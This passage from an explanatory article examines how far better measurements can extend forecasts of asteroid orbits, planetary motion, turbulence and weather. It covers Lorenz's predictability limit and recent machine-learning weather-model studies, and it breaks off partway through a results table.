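The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky every few nights with an 8.4-metre telescope. In June 2025 it announced that about ten hours of test observations had revealed 2,104 previously unknown asteroids, seven of them near-Earth objects. Its ten-year survey should also lengthen the observation arcs of many asteroids without anyone requesting follow-up observations. Borzych reports a projection that Rubin and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, will together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys have.

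Discovering more asteroids also creates a shortage of follow-up observations. De Wit and colleagues imagined a copy of 2024 YR4 only 10 metres across. Ground-based telescopes would have discovered it in December 2024 but lost sight of it in early February, while its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1 per cent. Webb could have followed it well into March and ruled out the impact. Because surveys are expected to find hundreds of thousands of new objects, AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) predicts high demand for Webb's help. In the near term, then, the supply of large telescopes limits these forecasts more than chaos does.

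### Why the exchange rate is good

More measurements keep improving predictions of asteroid orbits for several reasons. Six numbers, plus one or two for the effect of heat, are enough to describe an asteroid's motion, whereas a weather forecast needs millions. Gravity is the dominant force, and physicists know its law and the masses and positions of the Sun and planets very precisely. Errors grow slowly between close encounters with planets, so a new sighting years later can still correct the calculated orbit. Because the same asteroid returns, each new sighting also lengthens the observed arc, which makes the earlier sightings more useful.

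These advantages depend on the time span. A forecast of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century usually has to account for only a few close encounters. Over tens of thousands of years there may be dozens, each multiplying the error left by the one before. The forecast then needs exponentially more precision, as it does for pinball.

### The same limit over tens of millions of years

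The planets themselves are chaotic, but too slowly to notice in a human lifetime. In *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989), the astronomer Jacques Laskar simulated 200 million years of planetary motion, using equations that average over the planets' individual orbits, and found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets. As a rule of thumb, an error in the Earth's position grows tenfold every 10 million years, so an error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and we can no longer predict where on its orbit the Earth will be.

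Forecast length again grows logarithmically with measurement precision. A measurement a million times more precise, accurate to 15 thousandths of a millimetre, would extend that forecast by only 60 million years.

Some questions about the distant future still have statistical answers. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau (2009) ran 2,501 simulations of the Solar System over 5 billion years, shifting Mercury's starting orbit by less than a millimetre between runs. In about 1 per cent of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could collide with Venus or the Sun. The simulations show that such a collision is unlikely, although no measurement of Mercury could determine which of these futures will happen.

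Geologists can supply observations of past orbits that astronomers can't. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit alter the climate, which leaves regular layers in sea-floor sediment. Richard Zeebe and Lucas Lourens (2019) compared these layers with several computed histories of the Solar System and found one that matched the record back to about 58 million years ago. The layers extended the observations into a period that calculations from present-day measurements could not reliably reconstruct.

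Small bodies make it harder to extend the limit on forward prediction. Laskar and colleagues (2011) studied Ceres and Vesta, the two most massive bodies in the asteroid belt, which sometimes pass close to each other. They concluded that even with very precise spacecraft measurements, the positions of Ceres and Vesta become unpredictable after about 400,000 years. Because the two bodies pull slightly on the planets, this uncertainty spreads to the Earth's orbit, and the team estimated that its precise shape can be reconstructed only to about 60 million years. Measuring the Earth's position more accurately would do little to extend that limit, because the error comes from much smaller bodies whose motions become unpredictable far sooner.

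## Systems where finer measurement stops helping

In pinball, in the Lorenz system and among the planets, a more accurate starting measurement always lengthens the forecast, even if only slightly. In 1969 Lorenz argued that some fluids don't work this way. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) describes the two cases he distinguished. In some fluids, a forecaster can make the error at any chosen future time as small as they like by making the initial error small enough. In others, the future error never drops below a certain level unless the initial error is exactly zero. Lorenz concluded that the atmosphere is of the second kind.

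Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 cannot show such a limit because, as Physics Today notes, its equations do not describe how motions of different sizes affect each other. His 1972 talk about a butterfly and a tornado was an informal account of the 1969 result. The "butterfly effect" therefore originally meant a limit on prediction that better measurement can't extend, although most people now use it for ordinary chaos.

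### How error climbs from small eddies to large ones

A turbulent fluid contains eddies, or swirling motions, of many sizes. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) turns the smallest motions into heat. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed that between these extremes an eddy's speed depends only on its size ℓ and on ε, the rate at which each kilogram of fluid passes energy down to smaller eddies. The only combination of the two that has the units of speed is (εℓ)^(1/3). Dividing the size by the speed gives the turnover time, roughly how long the eddy takes to go round once:

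turnover time = ℓ / (εℓ)^(1/3) = ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3)

By Kolmogorov's rule, an eddy one-eighth the size of another moves half as fast but has only an eighth as far to go, so it turns over in a quarter of the time. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) assume that the largest eddies in the turbulent air near the ground are about 1 km across and move at about 3.4 metres per second. These eddies turn over in about five minutes, while a 1-metre eddy takes about three seconds.

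Suppose a forecaster knows every eddy above a certain size perfectly and nothing about the smaller ones. The unmeasured eddies push the next larger ones around in ways the forecast leaves out. After about one turnover time, the forecast is wrong about those as well, and the error begins to spread to the next size up, opposite to the direction in which energy moves.

Valadão and colleagues credit the meteorologist Douglas Lilly with the classic way of adding up these delays. A forecaster who measures only the largest eddies can forecast them for about one of their turnover times, T₀. Measuring eddies half that size as well adds the turnover time of those eddies, which is 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times T₀. Each further halving adds 0.63 times what the previous one added:

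T = T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + …)

The sum never exceeds T₀ / (1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 T₀, however many terms the forecaster adds.

| Smallest eddies measured, as a fraction of the largest | Forecast horizon, in turnover times of the largest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.63 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 |
| 1/16 | 2.43 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69 |
| no lower limit | 2.70 |

Measuring eddies down to one-sixteenth the size of the largest gives 90 per cent of the maximum forecast time. Near the ground, where the largest eddies are about a kilometre wide, sensors that detect eddies about 60 metres across would allow a forecast of about 12 minutes. Measuring all the smaller eddies would add about 80 seconds, and each halving of the sensor spacing takes eight times as many sensors to cover the same volume of air.

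The figure of 2.7 is approximate because the argument assumes that error takes exactly one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large. If it took two, the limit would still be finite, at about 5.4 turnover times.

### Lorenz's calculation

Lorenz reached his conclusion with a more detailed model, derived from an equation for a fluid that moves only in two dimensions. He used it to calculate the average energy of the forecast error in each of 21 size bands, from 19 metres to 40,000 km. When the error saturated in one band, he removed that band from the calculation except for its continuing effect on the others, and he continued until every band had saturated.

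Leung's *Weather Predictability* (2020) reproduces the resulting horizons. Motions 19 to 38 metres across became unpredictable after about three minutes, those of 1.2 to 2.4 km after 20 minutes, and those of 39 to 78 km after 3.6 hours. The largest motions on the planet stayed predictable for nearly 17 days. From one size band to the next, the horizon mostly grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8, compared with the 1.59 that Kolmogorov's rule predicts. These horizons depended little on the size of the motions in which the initial error began.

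A fluid of this kind therefore has a separate prediction horizon for each size of motion. A forecaster who can't extend the forecast of individual clouds may still be able to predict, days ahead, the weather system that contains them.

### Why the slope of the energy spectrum matters

Lorenz's result depends on how much energy the small eddies have. An energy spectrum gives the kinetic energy of a flow at each wavenumber k, where smaller eddies have larger k. On logarithmic axes, the spectrum of a turbulent flow is close to a straight line over a wide range of eddy sizes. Kolmogorov's theory gives this line a slope of −5/3, so the energy E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3).

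Leung uses dimensional analysis to derive the condition for a finite prediction horizon. If the time that error takes to spread to the next larger eddy size depends only on the wavenumber k and the energy spectrum E(k), it must be proportional to 1/√(k³E(k)), the only combination of the two with units of time. For a spectrum proportional to k^(−p), this time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2), so halving the eddy size multiplies it by 2^((p−3)/2).

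| Slope of the spectrum | Time added by each halving, relative to the one before | Longest possible forecast, in turnover times of the largest eddies |
|---|---|---|
| −5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| −7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| −3 | 1 | no limit |

When the energy spectrum has a slope of −3, eddies of every size have the same turnover time. Each halving of the smallest measured scale then adds the same amount of time to the forecast, as in ordinary chaos, so the forecast horizon has no upper limit. The horizon is also unlimited when the slope is steeper than −3, because small eddies are too weak to turn over faster than large ones. When the slope is shallower, small eddies turn over fast enough to keep the horizon finite, however fine the measurements.

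Lorenz calculated the factors for slopes of −5/3 and −7/3, and guessed by extrapolation that the limit would disappear at −3. To test this, Leung and colleagues recomputed his model with a slope of −3 and found that each halving added about 97 per cent as much time as the one before. They then ran five twin experiments with a simulated two-dimensional flow, in which the two runs of each pair differed only by an error at small scales. In these, each halving added about 85 per cent as much time as the one before. Both results point to a finite horizon even at −3, though the simulated flow had only a narrow range of sizes in which to measure the trend.

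The atmosphere's energy spectrum has both slopes. Aircraft measurements published in 1985 showed a slope close to −3 for wavelengths above about 400 km and close to −5/3 below that, whereas Lorenz had assumed −5/3 throughout. The shallower part produces the finite horizon. Leung simulated a flow with this combined spectrum and found that the steep large-scale part slows error growth in the neighbouring smaller motions. Fast error growth may therefore appear only when weather models represent motions a few kilometres across, which complicates any estimate of the horizon in days.

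### Joining ordinary chaos to Lorenz's limit

The limit and the logarithmic rule can both hold in the same fluid, for errors of different sizes. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent λ(δ), the growth rate of an error of size δ, makes this visible. For turbulence, Valadão and colleagues take δ to be an error in velocity and find two regimes:

λ(δ) ≈ 1/τ, if δ is well below the speed of the smallest eddies

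λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ², if δ is between the speeds of the smallest and largest eddies

Here τ is the turnover time of the smallest eddies that viscosity allows. The second line follows from Kolmogorov's rule. An eddy with speed δ has size δ³/ε, so its turnover time is δ²/ε, and the error grows at a rate of about one over that time.

When the initial error δ₀ and the tolerance Δ both fall in the second regime, adding up the time spent at each error size gives a forecast horizon proportional to Δ² − δ₀². If the initial error is half the tolerance, the forecast lasts 75 per cent as long as it would with a perfect measurement. If it is a tenth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts 99 per cent as long, so a better instrument can add at most the remaining 1 per cent. The turnover-time series gives the same answer, since eddies with a tenth of the speed are a thousandth of the size and so turn over in a hundredth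 of the time.

Valadão and colleagues checked the two regimes in a simplified computer model of turbulence by changing the viscosity a hundredfold. This changed the growth rate of the tiniest errors, but the growth curves for larger errors coincided. Earlier simulations of two- and three-dimensional turbulence showed the same pattern for larger errors, so it is not peculiar to the simplified model.

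### What viscosity changes

The main mathematical objection to calling the limit absolute is that real fluids have viscosity. Viscosity smooths out motion below a certain size, so there is a smallest eddy and the turnover-time series ends. Velocity errors smaller than that eddy's speed grow exponentially at a fixed rate, so the logarithmic rule applies again.

Leung and colleagues state the objection precisely for two-dimensional flow. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that in two dimensions the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a viscous fluid, have exactly one solution for each starting state, and that this solution changes continuously with the starting state. The error at time T is therefore at most some number L(T) times the initial error. A small enough initial error would then allow a forecast up to any chosen time, which seems to contradict Lorenz.

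They reconcile the two by examining the size of L(T), which grows exponentially with the accumulated steepness of the velocity changes in the flow, divided by the viscosity. If the spectrum is shallower than −3, including smaller eddies in a model makes those changes steeper. L(T) then keeps growing until the model resolves the scale at which viscosity smooths the flow, which Leung and colleagues consider practically impossible in the atmosphere. If the spectrum is steeper than −3, L(T) does not keep growing in this way. Mathematicians have not yet proved that the equations for three-dimensional flow have a single well-behaved solution for every initial state.

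Viscosity removes the limit on prediction in principle, but forecasters have no practical way to benefit from this in the air near the ground. By Bandak and colleagues' figures, the smallest eddies there are about half a millimetre across, move at about 3 cm per second and turn over in about 0.02 seconds. Once velocity errors are below 3 cm per second, each tenfold gain in accuracy extends the forecast by less than 0.05 seconds. Extending it by five minutes, the turnover time of the largest eddies, would require reducing the error by a factor of about 10^6,500.

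### Thermal noise

Even that route assumes the fluid follows its equations exactly. But the random motion of air molecules constantly disturbs the flow. In the equations for kilometre-wide eddies near the ground, the coefficient for this thermal noise is about 10^(−39), so modellers normally leave it out. Bandak and colleagues asked whether turbulence could still carry the noise up to the largest eddies.

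Existing computers can't simulate a turbulent fluid with realistic thermal noise at atmospheric conditions. The difficulty grows with the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's strength with its viscosity and determines the range of eddy sizes. The best simulations with thermal noise reach a Reynolds number of about 500 for nearly incompressible flow, compared with about 200 million for air near the ground. The team therefore used a shell model, which keeps one velocity for each eddy size, with each size half the one before, and added random kicks to represent molecular motion.

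They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the kicks. This is the position of a forecaster who has perfect sensors and equations and lacks only the molecular motions. Without the kicks, all the runs coincided. With them, the runs first drifted apart at the smallest sizes. The differences then spread to larger sizes, and each size became random in about 3.4 of its own turnover times. For air near the ground, this rule held for eddies larger than about 10 cm. It implies that a 10 cm eddy becomes random in about two seconds and a kilometre-wide one in about 17 minutes.

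Weakening the noise hardly delays this. Valadão and colleagues divide the error's growth into a short stage, in which the noise grows exponentially until it reaches the speed of the smallest eddies, and a long one, in which the error spreads to larger eddies. The strength of the noise affects only the short stage, and only logarithmically. Near the ground, noise ten times weaker would delay it by the same twentieth of a second as an instrument ten times more precise.

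Bandak and colleagues also compared runs at increasing Reynolds numbers (Re). At a fixed time, the distribution of velocities for eddies of a given size settled into a fixed form, which was the same for two kinds of noise. The differences between these runs were 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the noise alone would cause at that size. This randomness, which persists even as the noise and the viscosity both shrink towards zero, is called spontaneous stochasticity. It requires the noise to shrink slowly enough. Bandak and colleagues estimate the threshold at about exp(−√Re), and thermal noise is far above it.

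The Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid without viscosity, have infinitely many solutions for some rough starting states. Laplace's argument that a perfectly known state has only one future fails for such a fluid, because the equations do not determine which solution occurs. In any real flow, tiny disturbances determine it. Bandak and colleagues conclude that Lorenz's "formally deterministic" fluid must be this ideal one. A viscous fluid with no disturbances would still have a predictable future, provided its equations have a unique solution.

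The distribution remains predictable. A forecaster could calculate the odds of different wind speeds without knowing anything about the molecules, because any noise above the threshold produces the same odds. Bandak and colleagues argue that models should therefore produce sets of possible flows, and that even climate models with a 1 km grid will need random terms.

### How far the simplified models can be trusted

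A shell model does not represent space, so its eddies have a size and a speed but no position or shape, and it cannot represent a local disturbance. Eddies of each size interact only with those of similar size. In a real fluid, large eddies also sweep small ones along, and Valadão and colleagues suggest that this may be why tiny errors grow at a different rate in three-dimensional simulations than in the shell model. Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from a shell model, and they call it an open question whether spontaneous stochasticity occurs in real fluids.

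Critics of Lorenz's 1969 model object that it combines a two-dimensional equation with an energy spectrum of slope −5/3, while a two-dimensional flow stirred at large scales naturally produces a slope of −3. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this the primary objection. They put a different equation, for flows driven by temperature differences along a surface, into the same framework. The predictability horizon depended much more on the slope of the spectrum than on the equation, which largely answers the criticism as long as the slope is right.

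Another objection concerns how errors interact. Lorenz treated the error at each scale as a small disturbance until it saturated, which represents its later behaviour only crudely. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in the two-dimensional Euler equations, the full interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable, contrary to Lorenz's picture. This result also comes from a simplified flow, so it casts more doubt on any single estimate of the atmosphere's predictability limit than on the existence of a limit.

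Even if the limit is real, today's forecasts may fail before they reach it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that a modified Lorenz-type model gave a good estimate of how errors grew in detailed forecasts of two winter storms. In those forecasts, the initial error was greatest at the longest wavelengths. They infer that errors in the large-scale flow may often limit forecasts of motions tens to hundreds of kilometres across before error from the smallest eddies matters. Better measurements of the large-scale flow could still lengthen such forecasts.

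## How many days better observations could add to weather forecasts

The practical limit of weather forecasting is how far ahead forecasts can reach with present models and observations. The intrinsic limit is how far they could reach with a perfect model and nearly perfect observations. Better models and observations could add at most the difference between the two. In physics-based simulations, that difference is roughly three to six days for large weather systems in the middle latitudes. In a 2026 experiment, an AI weather model produced forecasts that stayed useful for almost four weeks, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the result.

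Forecasters usually judge the practical limit from maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height, typically around 5.5 km, rises and falls with the weather systems that steer conditions at the surface. Forecasters score these maps with the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast departures from the seasonal average with the observed ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the two are unrelated, and a forecast that scores above 0.6 counts as useful. By this measure, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts are useful for about ten days.

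Nobody has nearly perfect observations, so researchers estimate the intrinsic limit with twin experiments. They treat one model run as the true weather and a slightly altered run as the forecast, then count the days until the error stops growing. Because the same equations produce both runs, the forecast has no model error. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

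### Cutting today's errors to a tenth

Zhang and colleagues used the 9 km global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The ten starting states for each date differed by as much as ECMWF's uncertainty about the weather at that time. The team then repeated the forecasts with starting differences a tenth as large.

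With today's initial uncertainty, the differences between the forecasts in a set saturated after 10 to 12 days. Cutting that uncertainty to a tenth delayed saturation to 14 to 15 days, because the smaller errors took three or four days to grow to the size at which the ordinary forecasts had started, and then followed the same course. Measured by anomaly correlation, the forecast horizon moved from about 10 days to between 13 and 15.

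Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the initial error by 20 per cent would add about one day, and halving it about two. If every further halving also added two days, a tenfold cut would add 6.6 days. It added three to five, so the return had already begun to shrink. They describe the shrinkage with a simple equation for ε, the energy of the error as a fraction of its saturated value:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

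Here a is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms create new error even when ε is zero. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error saturates. Solving the equation gives the time T that an error takes to grow from ε₀ to a tolerance ε₁:

T = 1/(a + b) × ln[ (aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((1 − ε₁)(aε₀ + b)) ]

The initial error matters almost entirely through the term aε₀ + b. While aε₀ is much larger than b, each halving of the error extends the forecast by the same amount, as in ordinary chaos. Once ε₀ falls well below b/a, b dominates, and a more accurate start adds almost nothing. The tenfold cut had already brought the error to about that point. When Zhang and colleagues put an initial error of one ten-billionth into the equation, the curve barely moved, and they expect any further gain to be only hours or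 even minutes. They extrapolated this from the equation and didn't simulate errors that small.

One forecast from 24 December 2015 shows how little predictability remains after 15 days. Northern Europe was more than 5°C colder than normal, and the United States was close to normal. The standard forecast missed the European cold. Another run started from a state that differed from the standard one by only a tenth of today's uncertainty, and it predicted slight warmth in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States.

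As in Lorenz's 1969 calculation, smaller motions became unpredictable sooner. Even with the reduced initial errors, motions less than 200 km across became unpredictable within three days, those under 400 km within five, and those under 1,000 km within ten.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with an American model on a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. Errors grew at about the same rate as in ECMWF's model. This suggests that the result isn't specific to one model, though two short periods are a small sample. The team suspects that its estimate is, if anything, optimistic, because finer models would probably contain more sources of fast-growing error.

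### When thunderstorms start to matter

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, studied how the gain from more accurate starting conditions shrinks as forecasts approach the limit of predictability. They took 12 real weather situations from October 2016 to September 2017 and scaled today's uncertainty in the starting conditions to 100, 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 per cent. For each level they ran five 31-day forecasts with ICON, a German global model. Its 40 km grid is too coarse for individual thunderstorms, so they added a scheme that represents storms with random variation.

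Selz and colleagues defined the predictability time as the time until the spread of the winds at the 300-hectopascal level, near the jet stream, reached half of its normal variability. By this definition, they found that a perfect starting state would add four to five days. Cutting the uncertainty in that state by 90 per cent achieved almost all of this gain, and cutting it by 99.9 per cent added little more.

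The main cause of error growth changed as the initial uncertainty shrank. With today's uncertainty, errors grow mainly because the forecast misplaces large highs, lows and bends in the jet stream, which then carry one another to the wrong places. After a 90 per cent cut, errors grow first through the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in thunderstorms, and through the air that spreads out from the storm tops, and reach the large weather systems later. The finite limit that Lorenz proposed arises from this second route, which on average hardly affects present forecasts. Measuring small eddies and individual clouds more finely would therefore do little to improve a ten-day forecast until forecasters know the large-scale flow about ten times better than they do now.

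The exact limit depends on how a model represents clouds. When Selz and colleagues replaced the random storm scheme with a fixed one, the predictability time was 5 to 10 per cent longer, but only when the initial errors were small.

In a later talk, *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz separated what better starting states could add to forecasts from what better models could add.

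| Forecast | Predictability time |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's actual forecasts | 7 days |
| Perfect model, today's initial errors | 8.5 days |
| Perfect model, nearly perfect starting state | 13 days |

On these figures, a perfect model would add about a day and a half, and a nearly perfect starting state another four and a half days. The totals are lower than Zhang and colleagues' because the variable and the threshold are different, but the gain from a better starting state is almost the same. Craig and Selz think most of the improvement, about four days, can come from better data assimilation. If they are right, forecasters could get much of that gain by making better use of observations they already collect.

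Getting a 90 per cent cut from extra readings alone would take a hundred times as many, even if their errors were independent.

### Seventeen days from a hundredth of a degree

Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, started from far smaller errors. He ran a global model on a 4 km grid for 21 days from 19 October 2012, then made three copies that started at different points along the run. Each copy's starting state differed from the original only by random temperature changes of about a hundredth of a degree, far too small for any observing system to detect.

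At first the error energy doubled in under an hour, mostly in tropical thunderstorms and along fronts, so halving an error this small would have lengthened the forecast by less than an hour. After two days the growth settled to one doubling every 1.6 days as the error spread into large mid-latitude storm systems. Growth slowed abruptly on day 13, and the error saturated on day 17. Only one of the three pairs ran long enough to saturate, so Judt puts the limit at "around 2–3 weeks" and considers forecasts of day-to-day weather beyond a month most likely impossible, regardless of advances in technology.

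He also compared two imaginary forecasters, one who knows the atmosphere at every scale apart from a little random noise, and one who knows only the large weather systems. He estimated that the first could forecast at most two days further ahead. Most of the available forecast time therefore comes from measuring the large systems well, which takes far fewer sensors than measuring every cloud.

The usual scores may understate what forecasters can predict about particular events, because they compare runs point by point and so heavily penalise small shifts in position. In two of Judt's runs, a typhoon in the South China Sea had almost the same shape and position after seven and a half days, although the errors for motions of that size had nearly saturated by day five. Judt's model had no moving ocean, so he couldn't test whether the ocean makes the atmosphere more predictable.

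### Where the two-week figure came from

These simulations put the limit close to the two weeks often attributed to Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure instead to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so a forecast would last that long only if its initial error were about a seventh of the size at which errors stop growing. Each halving of the initial error would add another five days, so a constant doubling time is not evidence of a limit that better measurement couldn't extend.

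Vonich and Hakim also describe a series of papers from 2022 to 2024 in which Shen and co-authors argue that Lorenz's 1969 model demonstrates chaos well but cannot be used to estimate how many days ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. The model leaves out baroclinic instability, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and the processes that drain energy away. According to Vonich and Hakim, Lorenz had come to accept this criticism.

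The argument weakens Lorenz's estimate of the limit more than it weakens the idea that a limit exists. The models of Zhang, Selz and Judt include both missing processes and still lose predictability after two to three weeks. Errors also grow much faster in these models than in Charney's. Judt notes that estimates of the error-doubling time fell to between 1.2 and 1.7 days as models became more realistic.

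### Adjusting the start with knowledge of the outcome

Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit itself, using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather forecasting. GraphCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from archived observations), and doesn't solve the equations of air flow. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step to forecast further. The version they used has a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator.

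A computer can calculate how each input to a neural network affects its output, which let Vonich and Hakim search for a better starting state.

1. Run a two-day forecast from the ERA5 starting state and measure its error against what ERA5 shows actually happened.
2. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each of the 10.8 million starting numbers would change that error.
3. Adjust all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to a hundred times.
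4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and start again, until it covers two weeks.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. At ten days the average squared error was 86 per cent lower than in the unadjusted forecasts, so a typical error was a little over a third as large. The reduction was at least 77 per cent for every starting time. For 61 of the starting times they extended the adjustment to 32 days, using higher numerical precision. Those forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as the unadjusted ones were on day 5. Their anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and they were detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

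The adjustments were no larger than the typical error in a modern estimate of the weather. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate studies have found that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so part of the adjustment may correct a real fault in the data. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

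### Why no instrument could have found these states

The method used the weather of the following weeks, which instruments can't measure in advance. Vonich and Hakim showed that some starting states within the usual margin of error lead GraphCast to a good forecast, but they picked these out from countless others by checking the outcome, and they say they have no way of identifying them in real time. Lorenz's three-equation system also always has one starting state that gives a perfect forecast for ever, the true one, but this doesn't help a forecaster who can't distinguish it from its neighbours.

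The adjusted states may also differ from the true ones. A wrong starting state can improve a forecast by cancelling GraphCast's own errors, but even perfect observations would not produce that state. The adjustments may therefore reflect the model's errors as well as the actual state of the atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving all 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. If the states were simply closer to the truth, both models should have improved by about the same amount. After four days, GraphCast's error was 62 per cent lower, while Pangu-Weather's was 21 per cent lower, its largest improvement, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of the two starting times and has no input for vertical air motion. Even so, much of the improvement must be specific to GraphCast.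 The two models had improved by similar amounts in an earlier study of a single heatwave, but not in this larger sample.

Adjusting millions of numbers until the answer is right may also be overfitting, where a model matches the details of one outcome without capturing anything general. Vonich and Hakim reply that a two-week target contains 28 times as many numbers as the starting states, and that ten times more rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement. Both arguments weaken the concern, but neighbouring points and successive hours in a weather record are so alike that the target contains far less independent information than its size suggests.

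The result still challenges the theory that predictability has a finite limit. A one-degree grid can't represent thunderstorms, so if errors from thunderstorms ruin every large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state on that grid should give a useful four-week forecast. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. Alternatively, the adjustments, which were made with knowledge of the outcome, may have cancelled the storms' effect in advance.

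### Whether AI models can test the limit

Critics object that GraphCast and similar models are a poor test because small errors don't grow in them as they do in physics-based models. In 2023 Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather smaller and smaller initial errors. The tiniest errors grow fastest in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they kept growing at the same slow rate. Smaller initial errors therefore always extended the useful forecast, with no sign of a predictability limit. In 2026 Selz and Craig reported that models of several other designs also failed to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. Vonich and Hakim found that errors in GraphCast doubled about once a day from the third day until they saturated, with no rapid early phase.

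A model that lacks fast error growth cannot reveal a limit caused by that growth, so the objection would be decisive if the only evidence came from twin experiments inside these models. But Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with the recorded weather. They suggest that the lack of fast growth may not be a defect if the atmosphere's large systems really are that predictable.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the missing error growth and the models' accuracy to coarse training data. Reanalysis data leave out small, fast motions, and most of these models learn to forecast in steps of 6 to 24 hours. A network trained this way learns the average effect of small motions on large ones, but not how errors spread between them.

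The first test of the idea used a standard set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Twelve networks of identical design were trained on different amounts of detail. Those trained only on the slow variables at wide intervals gave good forecasts but did not reproduce the fast error growth. Those trained on full detail reproduced it, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate. In the networks trained on coarse data, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value.

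Pangu-Weather has four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. In the 1-hour version, small errors also grew rapidly and spread from small scales to large ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, and each run can add new errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid calling its behaviour a true butterfly effect, partly because its errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining.

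They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and a physics-based model run in reverse breaks down almost at once. The network trained on ERA5 still "predicted" the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. The system it had learned was therefore smoother and more reversible than the real atmosphere, which is a reason to be cautious about any limit measured inside such a model.

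Newer AI models generate an ensemble of possible futures instead of one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each that covered the five days from 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce how rapidly those differences first grow at small scales.

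The evidence for that failing is weak because it comes from one starting date and mostly from one model. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models started with differences as large as ECMWF's, which had already saturated, so no further growth was expected. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a neural network with conventional equations, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as expected, possibly because its grid is coarse.

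### Separating a wrong start from a wrong model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim examined what their earlier adjustments had corrected. For 36 dates in 2017, they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, again using the later weather. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state cut GraphCast's overall error score by 79 per cent, adjusting only the model cut it by 76 per cent, and adjusting both cut it by 80 per cent. The model adjustment used about 180,000 numbers, compared with 10.8 million for the starting state. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from a large improvement whether the starting state or the model was at fault, because correcting one can compensate for errors in the other.

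The researchers then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting state. The computer kept a change only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it improved only GraphCast's forecasts, the computer changed GraphCast instead.

| Reduction in error over ten days, from the adjusted starting state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
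| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

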